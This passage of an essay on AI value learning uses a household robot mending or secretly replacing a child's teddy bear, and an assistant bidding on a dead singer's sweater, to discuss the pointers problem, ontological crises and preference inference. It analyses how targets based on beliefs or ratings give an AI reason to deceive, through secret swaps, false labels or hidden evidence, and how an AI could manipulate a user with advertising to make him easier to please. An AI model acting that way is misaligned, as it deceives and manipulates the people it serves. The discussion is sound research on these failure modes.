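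The strength of this criticism depends on where reasons come from. On subjective theories, they come from people's preferences, or perhaps from the preferences people would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. Nebel argues that such theories can't plausibly condemn status quo bias as irrational, and the same reasoning seems to apply to someone who knows all the facts and still prefers an original. On objective theories, the features of an object must support a preference for it, so a defender of originals has to explain what is good about valuing a particular past. Sass suggests respect for a cultural heritage, or the virtue of having the right connection with it. This explanation fits the Gettysburg Address better than a film star's sweater, and it doesn't apply to a child's blanket. The child's own past with the blanket explains that case better, because it gives her a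 reason to prefer the blanket that a stranger doesn't have.

These arguments also leave open how much a history is worth. According to Harry (2007), Cohen declined in *The Truth in Conservatism* to say how far people should act on his principle when it conflicts with other considerations. A curator may have good reason to rescue the Gettysburg Address from a fire before its facsimile, but that doesn't settle how much danger she should face to do it.

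## What must an AI system keep track of to respect a preference for the original?

If people can reasonably value an object for its history, an AI system that acts for them has to take that history into account. Suppose a household robot finds that a child's teddy bear has a burnt ear. It can mend the bear, though the repair will show. Or it can use an old scan to make a perfect copy of the undamaged bear, put the copy on the child's bed and throw the original away. The robot's choice depends on its target, which is the measure it uses to score its options.

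### Four targets for a robot

The robot could have any of four targets:

- how the bear looks, feels and smells (the appearance target)
- what the bear is physically like, including parts nobody can see (the state target)
- what the bear is physically like, together with its past (the history target)
- what the child believes about the bear (the belief target)

If the robot stuffed the copy with shredded packaging, the child might never notice, so the copy could meet the appearance target while failing the state target. Neither target specifies which bear must be on the bed.

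Suppose the mended bear scores 6 out of 10 for both looks and physical condition, and the copy scores 10 for both. The child also gives 8 points for continuity, meaning that this is the bear she has always had. The robot earns those 8 points under the history target only if the bear is the original, and under the belief target if she thinks it is.

| What the robot does (invented scores) | Appearance | State | History | Belief |
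|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mends the bear | 6 | 6 | 14 | 14 |
| Swaps in the copy and tells her | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swaps in the copy secretly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 18 |

Under the appearance and state targets, the copy beats mending by 10 points to 6. Under the history target, mending wins by 14 to 10. Under the belief target, the secret swap scores highest, with 10 points for looks and 8 because the child wrongly believes the object is the original.

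The copy in this example is in better condition than the mended bear. If the robot instead made an exact copy of the mended bear and secretly swapped the two, both would score 6 on appearance and state and 14 on belief. The robot would have a reason to keep the original only under the history target, which scores the original 14 and the copy 6.

The history target doesn't always favour the original. If the mended bear scored only 1 out of 10 for looks, its total would be 9, and the copy's would still be 10. The copy would also score higher if the child gave continuity fewer than 4 points. Most children in Hood and Bloom's experiment accepted a supposed copy of an ordinary toy, so a robot shouldn't assume that every toy is irreplaceable.

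Designers would also have to decide what counts as continuity. A robot could replace the bear's ear this year, its fur the next and its stuffing the year after, much as caretakers replaced the planks of the ship of Theseus. If continuity were all or nothing, the robot might have no reason to save any of the original material until it reached the last piece.

### Why the belief target fails

Under the belief target, the robot loses 8 points if it tells the child the truth about the swap. It therefore has a reason to deceive her, even though nobody designed it to lie.

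This reason remains even if she might find out. If she discovers the swap with probability *p*, the secret swap has an expected score of 18 − 8*p*, which is higher than the 14 points for mending whenever *p* is below one half. Designers could subtract another 12 points for her distress if she finds out. The secret swap would then score higher than mending only when *p* was below one fifth, but the robot would have even more to gain from hiding the evidence.

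A child who cares about the bear itself doesn't get what she wants if she is successfully deceived. If her parents asked her beforehand whether the robot could swap the bear as long as she never found out, she would probably say no. The belief target doesn't account for that answer, because she will be content after the swap.

Some people may care only about the experience, such as those who said that unknowingly seeing a painting in a mirror would be the same as seeing the original. The belief target might suit them. Beliefs also matter to people who care about an object's history. For example, a child would be miserable if she wrongly thought the robot had swapped her mended bear. The robot should correct her by showing her the old stitching, rather than give her whatever belief makes her happiest.

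### The pointers problem

John Wentworth describes the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI system that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide that doesn't appear in the pictures, so he ranks it as highly as a similar world without the genocide. If he gives a low rank only to worlds whose pictures show mass graves in the news, the system may learn that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

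Wentworth explains the mistake with a simplified model of a person. The person has a model of the world that contains many variables, *X*, and a utility function, *u*(*X*), that assigns a value to each possible world. Most of the variables are latent, meaning the person infers them but doesn't directly observe them. For example, someone sees a smile and infers happiness. The person can act only on an estimate of *u*(*X*), but wants the true value to be high. As Wentworth puts it, if an AI system tricks him into thinking things are great, "that does not make things great".

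The identity of the child's bear is a latent variable in this sense. She infers from the brown fur and familiar smell that this is the bear she has always had. After a secret swap, she estimates the bear's value at 18 points, but its true value is 10. Looking more closely would not correct her estimate, because she needs evidence about what happened while she was at school.

To aim for what the child actually values, the robot needs something in its model of the world that corresponds to "my bear" in the child's. If it records toys only by type, such as "brown bear, 30 centimetres", the original and the duplicate fit the same description, and no scoring rule based on that description could distinguish them. The robot needs a separate entry for each object and has to link that entry to the same object over time.

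This case is easier than some of Wentworth's. He also considers a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which may not correspond to anything in the world that the AI system could track. But the bear's past really happened, and the robot can represent it as a series of events without supposing that the bear's atoms carry labels.

Wentworth also considers asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. He expects this to fail when people can't predict what an action will do or when the action doesn't fit their understanding of the world, as someone from before modern science might have no way to think about genetic engineering. Asking about actions should work fairly well for the bear, because a child understands the difference between mending it and swapping it. It would work less well if the robot asked whether it could replace 80 per cent of the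 bear's fibres.

### Why training may not reveal the right target

Designers may not choose a target by hand. They may rely on value learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, statements or feedback so that an AI system can act on it. Suppose the robot has washed or mended thousands of toys, and children have rated the results. The ratings, which are again invented, were 14 for toys that looked 6 out of 10, 16 for toys that looked 8, and 18 for toys that looked 10. One formula that fits is:

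rating = looks + 8 × continuity

In the formula "looks + 8 × continuity", continuity is 1 for an original and 0 for a copy. Every toy in the data was an original, so continuity was always 1, and the formula "looks + 8" fits equally well. "Physical condition + 8" also fits if the toys that looked better were in better condition. "Looks + 8 × believed continuity" fits too, because the children always knew the toys were their own.

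These formulas correspond to the four targets. (Adding 8 points to every option doesn't change which one the robot picks.) The formulas give the same score to every toy in the data, but for a secretly swapped copy that scores 10 out of 10 for looks, the history formula gives 10 and the others give 18. Even a million more ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which formula is right.

Ratings of openly swapped toys would help, because a child who knew about the swap would give the copy 10, which would count against the appearance and state formulas. But the history and belief formulas both predict that rating. They disagree only when the child is mistaken, such as when her bear is swapped secretly. She would then give the copy 18, as the belief formula predicts. Ratings from people who don't know what the robot did can therefore make the wrong target look right.

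*the pointers problem distilled* similarly argues that an AI system that relies only on human feedback about which world is better will optimise for people's estimates of their values. It may therefore treat suffering that nobody can see as acceptable. The bear's case suggests that getting ratings from someone who knows what happened would partly fix this. A parent who had watched the swap could give it 10 on the child's behalf.

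People's everyday choices also provide few direct tests of a preference for the original, because hardly anyone has had the chance to exchange a beloved object for a perfect duplicate. Wentworth points out that even a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about how much they value things their choices never affect. De Font-Reaulx describes a related "value generalization problem" in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. People care about more than they can show through their actions, so an AI system has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

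This is an argument about what such data can show, not a finding about a particular robot. Real systems may also learn from books and conversations, which contain many stories about keepsakes and forgeries. But a robot trained to get high ratings could correctly predict that the child would object to a swap and still make it.

### Memory, records and irreversible choices

Designers who choose the history target need a history-dependent utility function, which takes in the whole sequence of states, *U*(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ). A function of the bear's final state alone, *U*(*s*), must give a bear and its perfect duplicate the same score. A history-dependent function can score them differently because they came about in different ways.

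The robot therefore needs a memory for individual objects. If two identical bears come out of the washing machine together, the robot can tell which belongs to which child only if it kept track of them or somebody marked one. It doesn't need to remember everything. The child cares that she slept with the bear for years, but probably not who delivered it to the shop. A complete record would also require watching the family constantly, which they might reasonably refuse.

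The robot's own memory isn't enough, because many important events happened before it arrived. It would have to learn from the family, for example, that a grandmother knitted a particular sweater. It therefore needs a provenance record, which is an account of where an object came from and who has had it. Such records can be wrong, so the robot should treat them as evidence of the past. If its goal were simply to have an object recorded as "original", it could earn the 8 points by moving the bear's label to the copy.

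When records are missing, current AI models are poor at identifying an original by inspection. *CArtBench* (2026), a set of tests on Chinese art, includes ten pairs of pictures, each with an authentic work and an imitation. The best models picked the authentic work in six pairs, and most got about four or five right. Random guessing would get at least six right 38 per cent of the time. Ten pairs are too few to rank the models. Even a perfect connoisseur couldn't tell an original from a perfect duplicate without knowing its history.

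Robots that keep track of ownership already do part of what the history target requires. *Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that learns who owns which objects and who may use them, and another that infers owners partly by asking questions. But a robot can know that a bear belongs to a child without knowing whether she would accept a copy, since she would own the copy too.

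A robot with the history target also has reason to be cautious before it throws anything away. It can improve the mended bear's looks later, but it can never give the copy the original's past. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the child gives continuity 8 points and a 70 per cent chance that she gives it none. Mending has an expected score of 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.4 and swapping scores 10, so a robot that had to decide immediately would swap.

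If the robot keeps the bear and asks her first, it can mend the bear if she cares and swap it if she doesn't. The expected score is then 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2. Asking is worthwhile unless the interruption lowers the score by more than 1.2 points, even though the robot estimates only a 30% chance that she cares. The robot would lose this advantage if it threw the bear away before asking.

A robot would be useless if it asked about every object, including paper cups, so it has to guess which ones might matter. Psychological research suggests some signs, such as that a child sleeps with the object or that somebody has named it. Whether robots could use these signs reliably is untested.

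### What researchers have tested in language models

No published experiment appears to have asked a language model to choose between an original and an exact copy, or to predict which one a person would choose. The closest experiments concern ownership, authorship and categories. They do not establish whether a model that shows a preference can also predict it in someone else, as a robot would need to do.

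Xiao and colleagues tested judgments about ownership, which often depend on an object's history. They wrote 42 stories in which two or more people had a claim to something, and asked 108 people in China and 24 versions of language models to divide 100 points among the claimants. On average, a person agreed with a model on where 70 of the points should go, the same as with another person. Two models agreed on 83 points, so the models' answers varied less than people's.

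The models also weighed histories differently from people in some stories. In one, somebody uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they can pick it up, and another person later finds and takes it. People generally said the amber belonged entirely to the later finder. The models fell into two groups, one typically giving the first person 60 points and the other 30. In other stories, one person makes something out of another's material. When the material was gold instead of grass, people gave the maker 43 fewer points, but the models gave only 21 fewer. Several details changed between those stories, so the value of the material may not explain the whole difference.

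When people disagreed, the models sometimes gave a compromise answer. In a story about a shared tent, one group of people gave the buyer about half the points and another gave the buyer all of them. The models gave the buyer about 70, which matched neither group. A similar compromise would serve the owners of teddy bears badly. If one child gives continuity 8 points and another gives it none, the average is 4, and mending and swapping tie at 10 points each. A robot that used the average would not favor either option, although each child clearly prefers one. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether the models' stated judgments affect their actions.

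An experiment on authorship comes closer to testing a preference based on history. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found that AI models favoured writing labelled as human-written even more strongly than people did. A model can therefore respond to what it reads about an object's origin. But a robot with an exaggerated preference for originals would also misrepresent what its owners want. It might refuse to replace a broken toy that a child would gladly exchange.

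Owning something seems to affect models differently from people. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), all the tested models reversed the endowment effect, with lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. Several of the models, such as Qwen3-4B, were small, and larger ones might behave differently. A model also has no possessions to grow attached to, so its prices may reveal little about how well it understands a child's attachment.

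Older experiments covered kinds instead of individuals. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues gave transformation stories to two early language models, GPT-3 and BLOOM. On Keil's stories, GPT-3 gave the same answer as most people 49 per cent of the time and BLOOM 42 per cent. In new stories, GPT-3 gave far more weight to what a thing was for than to how it looked. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) report that a newer model, GPT-4, answered that the raccoon altered to look like a skunk was still a raccoon but that the altered coffeepot had become a bird feeder. Older children give the same answers. However, these were single answers from GPT-4, and Han and colleagues warn that the questions may have been in its training data.

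Familiar questions can make a model seem to understand more than it does. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), four models gave much the same moral judgments as people on 30 existing stories but hardly changed their answers when small rewordings changed the meaning. For example, people thought it was wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, whereas models tended to call both wrong. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are less capable than newer systems.

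A test of how a model treats originals and copies should therefore use new stories and change one fact at a time, such as whether the child owns the bear or knows about the swap. It should also put the model in charge of a simulated household where it can throw the old bear away, because a model that recommends mending the bear when asked might still swap it secretly if that would earn a higher rating.

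## What should an AI system do if the valued essence does not exist?

Suppose a fan asks an AI shopping assistant to bid for a dead singer's sweater because he wants "the sweater with her essence in it". The assistant finds that she wore the sweater on tour and that nobody has washed it since. Its model of the world can include the wool, the skin cells and the tour, but it contains no essences.

If the assistant's goal refers to essences, it faces an ontological crisis, because its improved model of the world no longer contains them. *The Pointers Problem* presents this as a dilemma. The assistant will make false predictions if it adopts the fan's model, but the thing he values may have no definition in the assistant's own model.

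### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes a way to carry an agent's goal over from an old model of the world to a better one. The agent has a utility function *U* that scores the states of its old model, *O*₀. When it adopts the better model, *O*₁, it needs a function φ that translates each state of *O*₁ into a state of *O*₀, or into a probability distribution over several. It can then score a new state *s* by translating it and applying the old utility function, *U*(φ(*s*)).

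To find φ, the agent also needs a second function that translates old states into new ones. It can then use each model to imitate the other. For example, it can translate a new state into an old one, use the old model to predict what moving right would do, and translate the result back. De Blanc's method searches for the pair of functions that makes such predictions most accurate in both directions, about both the effects of actions and the agent's observations.

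De Blanc tested his method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares and then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new centre square about equally between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

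For the sweater, the method's answer would depend on how the fan thinks essences behave. If he thinks wearing puts the essence in and washing takes it out, the essence behaves like traces of sweat and skin, so the translated goal would be an unwashed sweater. If he thinks the essence survives washing, it behaves like the fact that she wore the sweater, so a washed one would do equally well.

Some beliefs cannot be translated. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines one kind of translation as a linear function that turns one model's description of a situation into the other's. If the fan thinks that two sweaters with the same physical make-up and history differ in essence, no function can turn the assistant's description into the fan's, because the assistant describes both sweaters identically.

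*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when translation is guaranteed between two agents who make the same predictions about some pieces of evidence but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's variable is certain to be a function of the other's if it accounts for everything the pieces of evidence have in common and can be worked out from any one piece alone. Temperature meets both conditions when the pieces of evidence are separate parts of a gas at equilibrium. "She wore this sweater" comes close, since either a tour photograph or a stylist's diary could establish it. An essence that might be present or absent whatever the evidence shows fails the second condition.

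Even a perfect translation only identifies what fills the role of the essence in the fan's predictions, not whether he would still want it if he knew the truth. Someone who learns that the "essence" was dried sweat may well lose interest in it.

### Rescuing a value or rewinding it

Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of rescuing a utility function addresses what someone should value after learning that a valued essence does not exist. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* gives the example of a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Its members could conclude that warmth isn't real and stop caring about it, or they could accept that warmth was always moving particles and go on preferring warm summers. The article recommends the second response as a default, so that when a valued thing turns out to consist of something else, people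 value that something else in the same way.

The singer's essence is a harder case because it doesn't turn out to consist of anything. It is like caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Someone who valued caloric could look for the nearest real thing, perhaps electricity, but that would be a silly substitute. A few skin cells, the nearest physical counterpart to the singer's essence, might be just as silly. Arbital suggests "rewind and rescue" instead, which means going back to the feeling that came before the false theory and finding what fits it in the real world. If the fan loved the singer's songs and wanted to feel close to her before he heard about essences, the assistant should start from that wish.

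Rewinding works only if the fan had the feeling before he learned the false theory. If he felt from the start that something of her was in the wool, he has no earlier feeling to return to, and he can only give this one up or find a real object for it. Logic doesn't determine which he should do. The article concedes that a person who stops valuing warmth is as consistent as one who values moving particles, so its argument for rescue appeals to intuition.

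Rescuing the value may also mean replacing the essence with more than one real thing. If people had valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chilli peppers, they would discover that they had valued two different things. The essence of a sweater may divide similarly, into the fact that the singer wore it and the traces she left. Tobia and colleagues found that people have two criteria for kinds such as water. Their finding didn't concern individual possessions, but it is a further reason not to assume that "her essence" refers to one thing. The assistant has to make a single bid, but it can record the history and the traces separately and weight each. It would then record a washed sweater as having all the history and none of the traces, which is more informative than recording "half an essence".

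### Four responses to the request

The assistant could disregard the fan's preference for the celebrity's sweater and buy him an ordinary one. He would save money and wouldn't be paying for an imaginary essence. But if he also wanted something she had worn, the assistant would have disregarded a preference that involved no mistake.

The assistant could treat the fan's preference as one about the sweater's causal history and look for a sweater that she wore, washed or not. It can check this against photographs and receipts, and the fan could keep his preference without believing anything false. However, he might not care about history once he stopped believing in the essence, in which case the assistant would be spending his money on a more defensible preference that he doesn't have.

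Transferring the preference to the fan's experience would mean buying whatever makes him feel closest to her. This suits someone who mainly wants comfort, and a recording of her voice might comfort him more than any sweater. But an assistant that aims only at the feeling has the same reason to deceive him as a robot that scores a child's beliefs about her bear. The assistant could sew a false label into a cheap copy. De Blanc raises a similar objection to defining an agent's goals by its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the signal only stands in for changes in the world and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

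Finally, the assistant could explain the facts and ask the fan what he wants. It might say that washing removes sweat and skin but can't change who wore the sweater, and that it has found no evidence of anything else in the wool. This lets him interpret his own wish, but it takes time, may upset someone who is grieving, and may seem patronising if he meant "essence" figuratively. His answer may also depend on how the assistant phrases the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the questions come in a different order.

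It is best for an assistant to ask the fan by default before making an expensive or irreversible choice, such as having the sweater cleaned. For a small purchase, it can reasonably guess that he cares about the object's causal history, because that guess picks the object he would choose and relies on a fact about its past. But an assistant that never asks has to infer his wishes from his behavior.

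### Two readings of the same bids

Suppose the fan would pay up to $500 for the unwashed sweater and $400 for the same sweater washed. He may value contact itself, and pay less because he wants traces of the singer in the wool and knows that washing removes them. Or he may value a link to the singer and wrongly think that washing weakens it. The amounts in the table are invented.

| | He values contact | He values a link |
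|---|---|---|
| Bid for the unwashed sweater | $500 | $500 |
| Bid for the washed sweater | $400 | $400 |
| Bid for the washed sweater once he understands that washing can't change who wore it | $400 | $500 |
| Should the assistant buy the washed sweater for $450? | No | Yes |

His original bids are the same on both readings, so more bids of the same kind wouldn't help the assistant choose between them. But the assistant should buy the washed sweater at $450 only if he values the link.

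Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes the person's biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that behaviour regardless. The fan's behaviour is even compatible with his hating the singer and failing to act on that hatred.

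We might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule this out, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. Measured by the length of the shortest program that describes them, in any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The fan values nothing and just behaves as he does.
- He values doing exactly what he does at each moment.
- He values the opposite and always picks the worst option.

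For any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same complexity that reverses both the values and the planner. They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because sensible explanations have to specify many detailed biases.

People nevertheless work out one another's wishes every day. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply, about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions make it easy to rule out the reading that the fan secretly hates the singer. They are less helpful for choosing between the two readings in the table, because both describe a believable person.

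### What extra evidence can add

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples shows what sort of evidence would help. Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls, or matches his bet, instead of folding. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but if she could see Bob's cards, her choice would show which was right.

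Telling the fan what washing does is like showing Alice the cards. If he then raises his bid for the washed sweater to $500, he probably values the link. The assistant could also ask him beforehand what he thinks washing does, or ask how much he would pay for a rehearsal tape that the singer made but never handled. Someone who cares only about physical contact should have little interest in the tape.

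The theorem still applies to all of this, because it already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. We can use the fan's second bid to choose between the readings only if we assume that he understood the explanation, believed it, and didn't change his values on hearing it. He may also accept the facts and still feel reluctant, as many of Kim and Kim's students did about washed sweaters, so the assistant would have to ask whether he wants to act on that feeling.

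Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person. If Alice were a program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's confident manner. But we would have to know that a variable labelled "cards" really represented the cards, and the variables in a fan's brain have no labels. The limit also applies to rational people. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), we can infer a competent agent's model of the world from its behaviour if we already know its goal, but we can't infer both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

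### Inferring preferences and false beliefs together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, supplied such assumptions and built a program around them. In one example, a man walks a roundabout route through a small grid of streets and eats at a vegetarian café. The noodle shop on his route is closed. He probably set out for noodles if he thought it was open, but if he knew it was closed, his route is no evidence of whether he likes them. The program therefore assigns probabilities to combinations of preferences and beliefs, such as "likes noodles and thinks the shop is open".

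The program assumes that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability and tend to choose what they expect to be best. The chance of an action is proportional to *e*^(α × expected utility), where a higher α makes choices less random. The program starts with a prior probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, set before anyone acts. It then multiplies each prior by the probability of the person's actions under that combination.

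Suppose the assistant starts out thinking the fan is equally likely to value the link or contact, and his original bids don't change that. It expects a fan who values the link to raise his bid after the explanation with probability 0.8, allowing for some who don't believe it, and a fan who values contact to do so with probability 0.1. If he raises his bid, the probability that he values the link becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89 per cent. If he doesn't, it falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18 per cent. These figures are invented, and a different prior would change them. A program with no variable for beliefs about washing couldn't make this inference, and would have to treat every low bid as a preference or as noise.

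Evans and colleagues tested their program against human judgment. In one experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, by a route that avoided temptation. The program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person really preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants thought so. This shows that the program can reason somewhat like people, but not that either was right. Evans and colleagues want alternatives to human judgment as the standard. Human judgment would be an especially doubtful standard for essences, because judges who also feel that washing removes something of the singer wouldn't count the fan's belief as a mistake.

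### Correcting people and deferring to them

An assistant that always defers to the fan will leave him with a false belief that may cost him money. But if it corrects his preferences as well as his beliefs, it may override something he values. For example, it might decide that he must want the link and have the sweater cleaned. If he valued the traces, the assistant can't put them back.

Correction can also become manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves that function badly. They show that a system trying to satisfy someone may have a reason to do this. Suppose that leaving the fan alone is worth 10 points. The assistant could instead bombard him with advertising until he craves cheap copies, which it can supply by the thousand. It assigns a 1 per cent probability that this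 craving would count as what he truly wants, in which case satisfying it is worth 1,000 points. Otherwise the copies are worth 5. The expected score from manipulating him is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the assistant would do it.

By this definition, telling the fan the truth about washing helps him if he values the link, while the advertising overrides him. But the assistant can apply the definition only if it knows what he values, which is what it is trying to find out. Armstrong and Mindermann also admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. Designers would therefore need a separate rule about methods, for instance that the assistant may give the fan accurate and relevant information but may not try to make him easier to please.

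Deference has a different danger when the essence supposedly belongs to a group of people. Suppose a landlord tells an AI letting agent to avoid tenants of a certain race because he thinks they share a dishonest nature. The nearest real counterpart to a racial essence is ancestry, so a system that moved his preference to causal history would screen applicants by ancestry. It would no longer rely on a nonexistent essence, but it would still discriminate. Explaining the facts might change his mind, but if it didn't, the system should still refuse, because his preference harms the applicants, while any harm from the fan's preference falls mostly on the fan himself.

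A system should not discard a value just because it grew out of a belief in hidden natures. Arbital gives the example of the Christian belief that God created all souls equal, which seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Someone who stops believing in souls has no reason to become less opposed to slavery. Before discarding such a value, a system has to consider whether the person still endorses it and what acting on it would do to other people.
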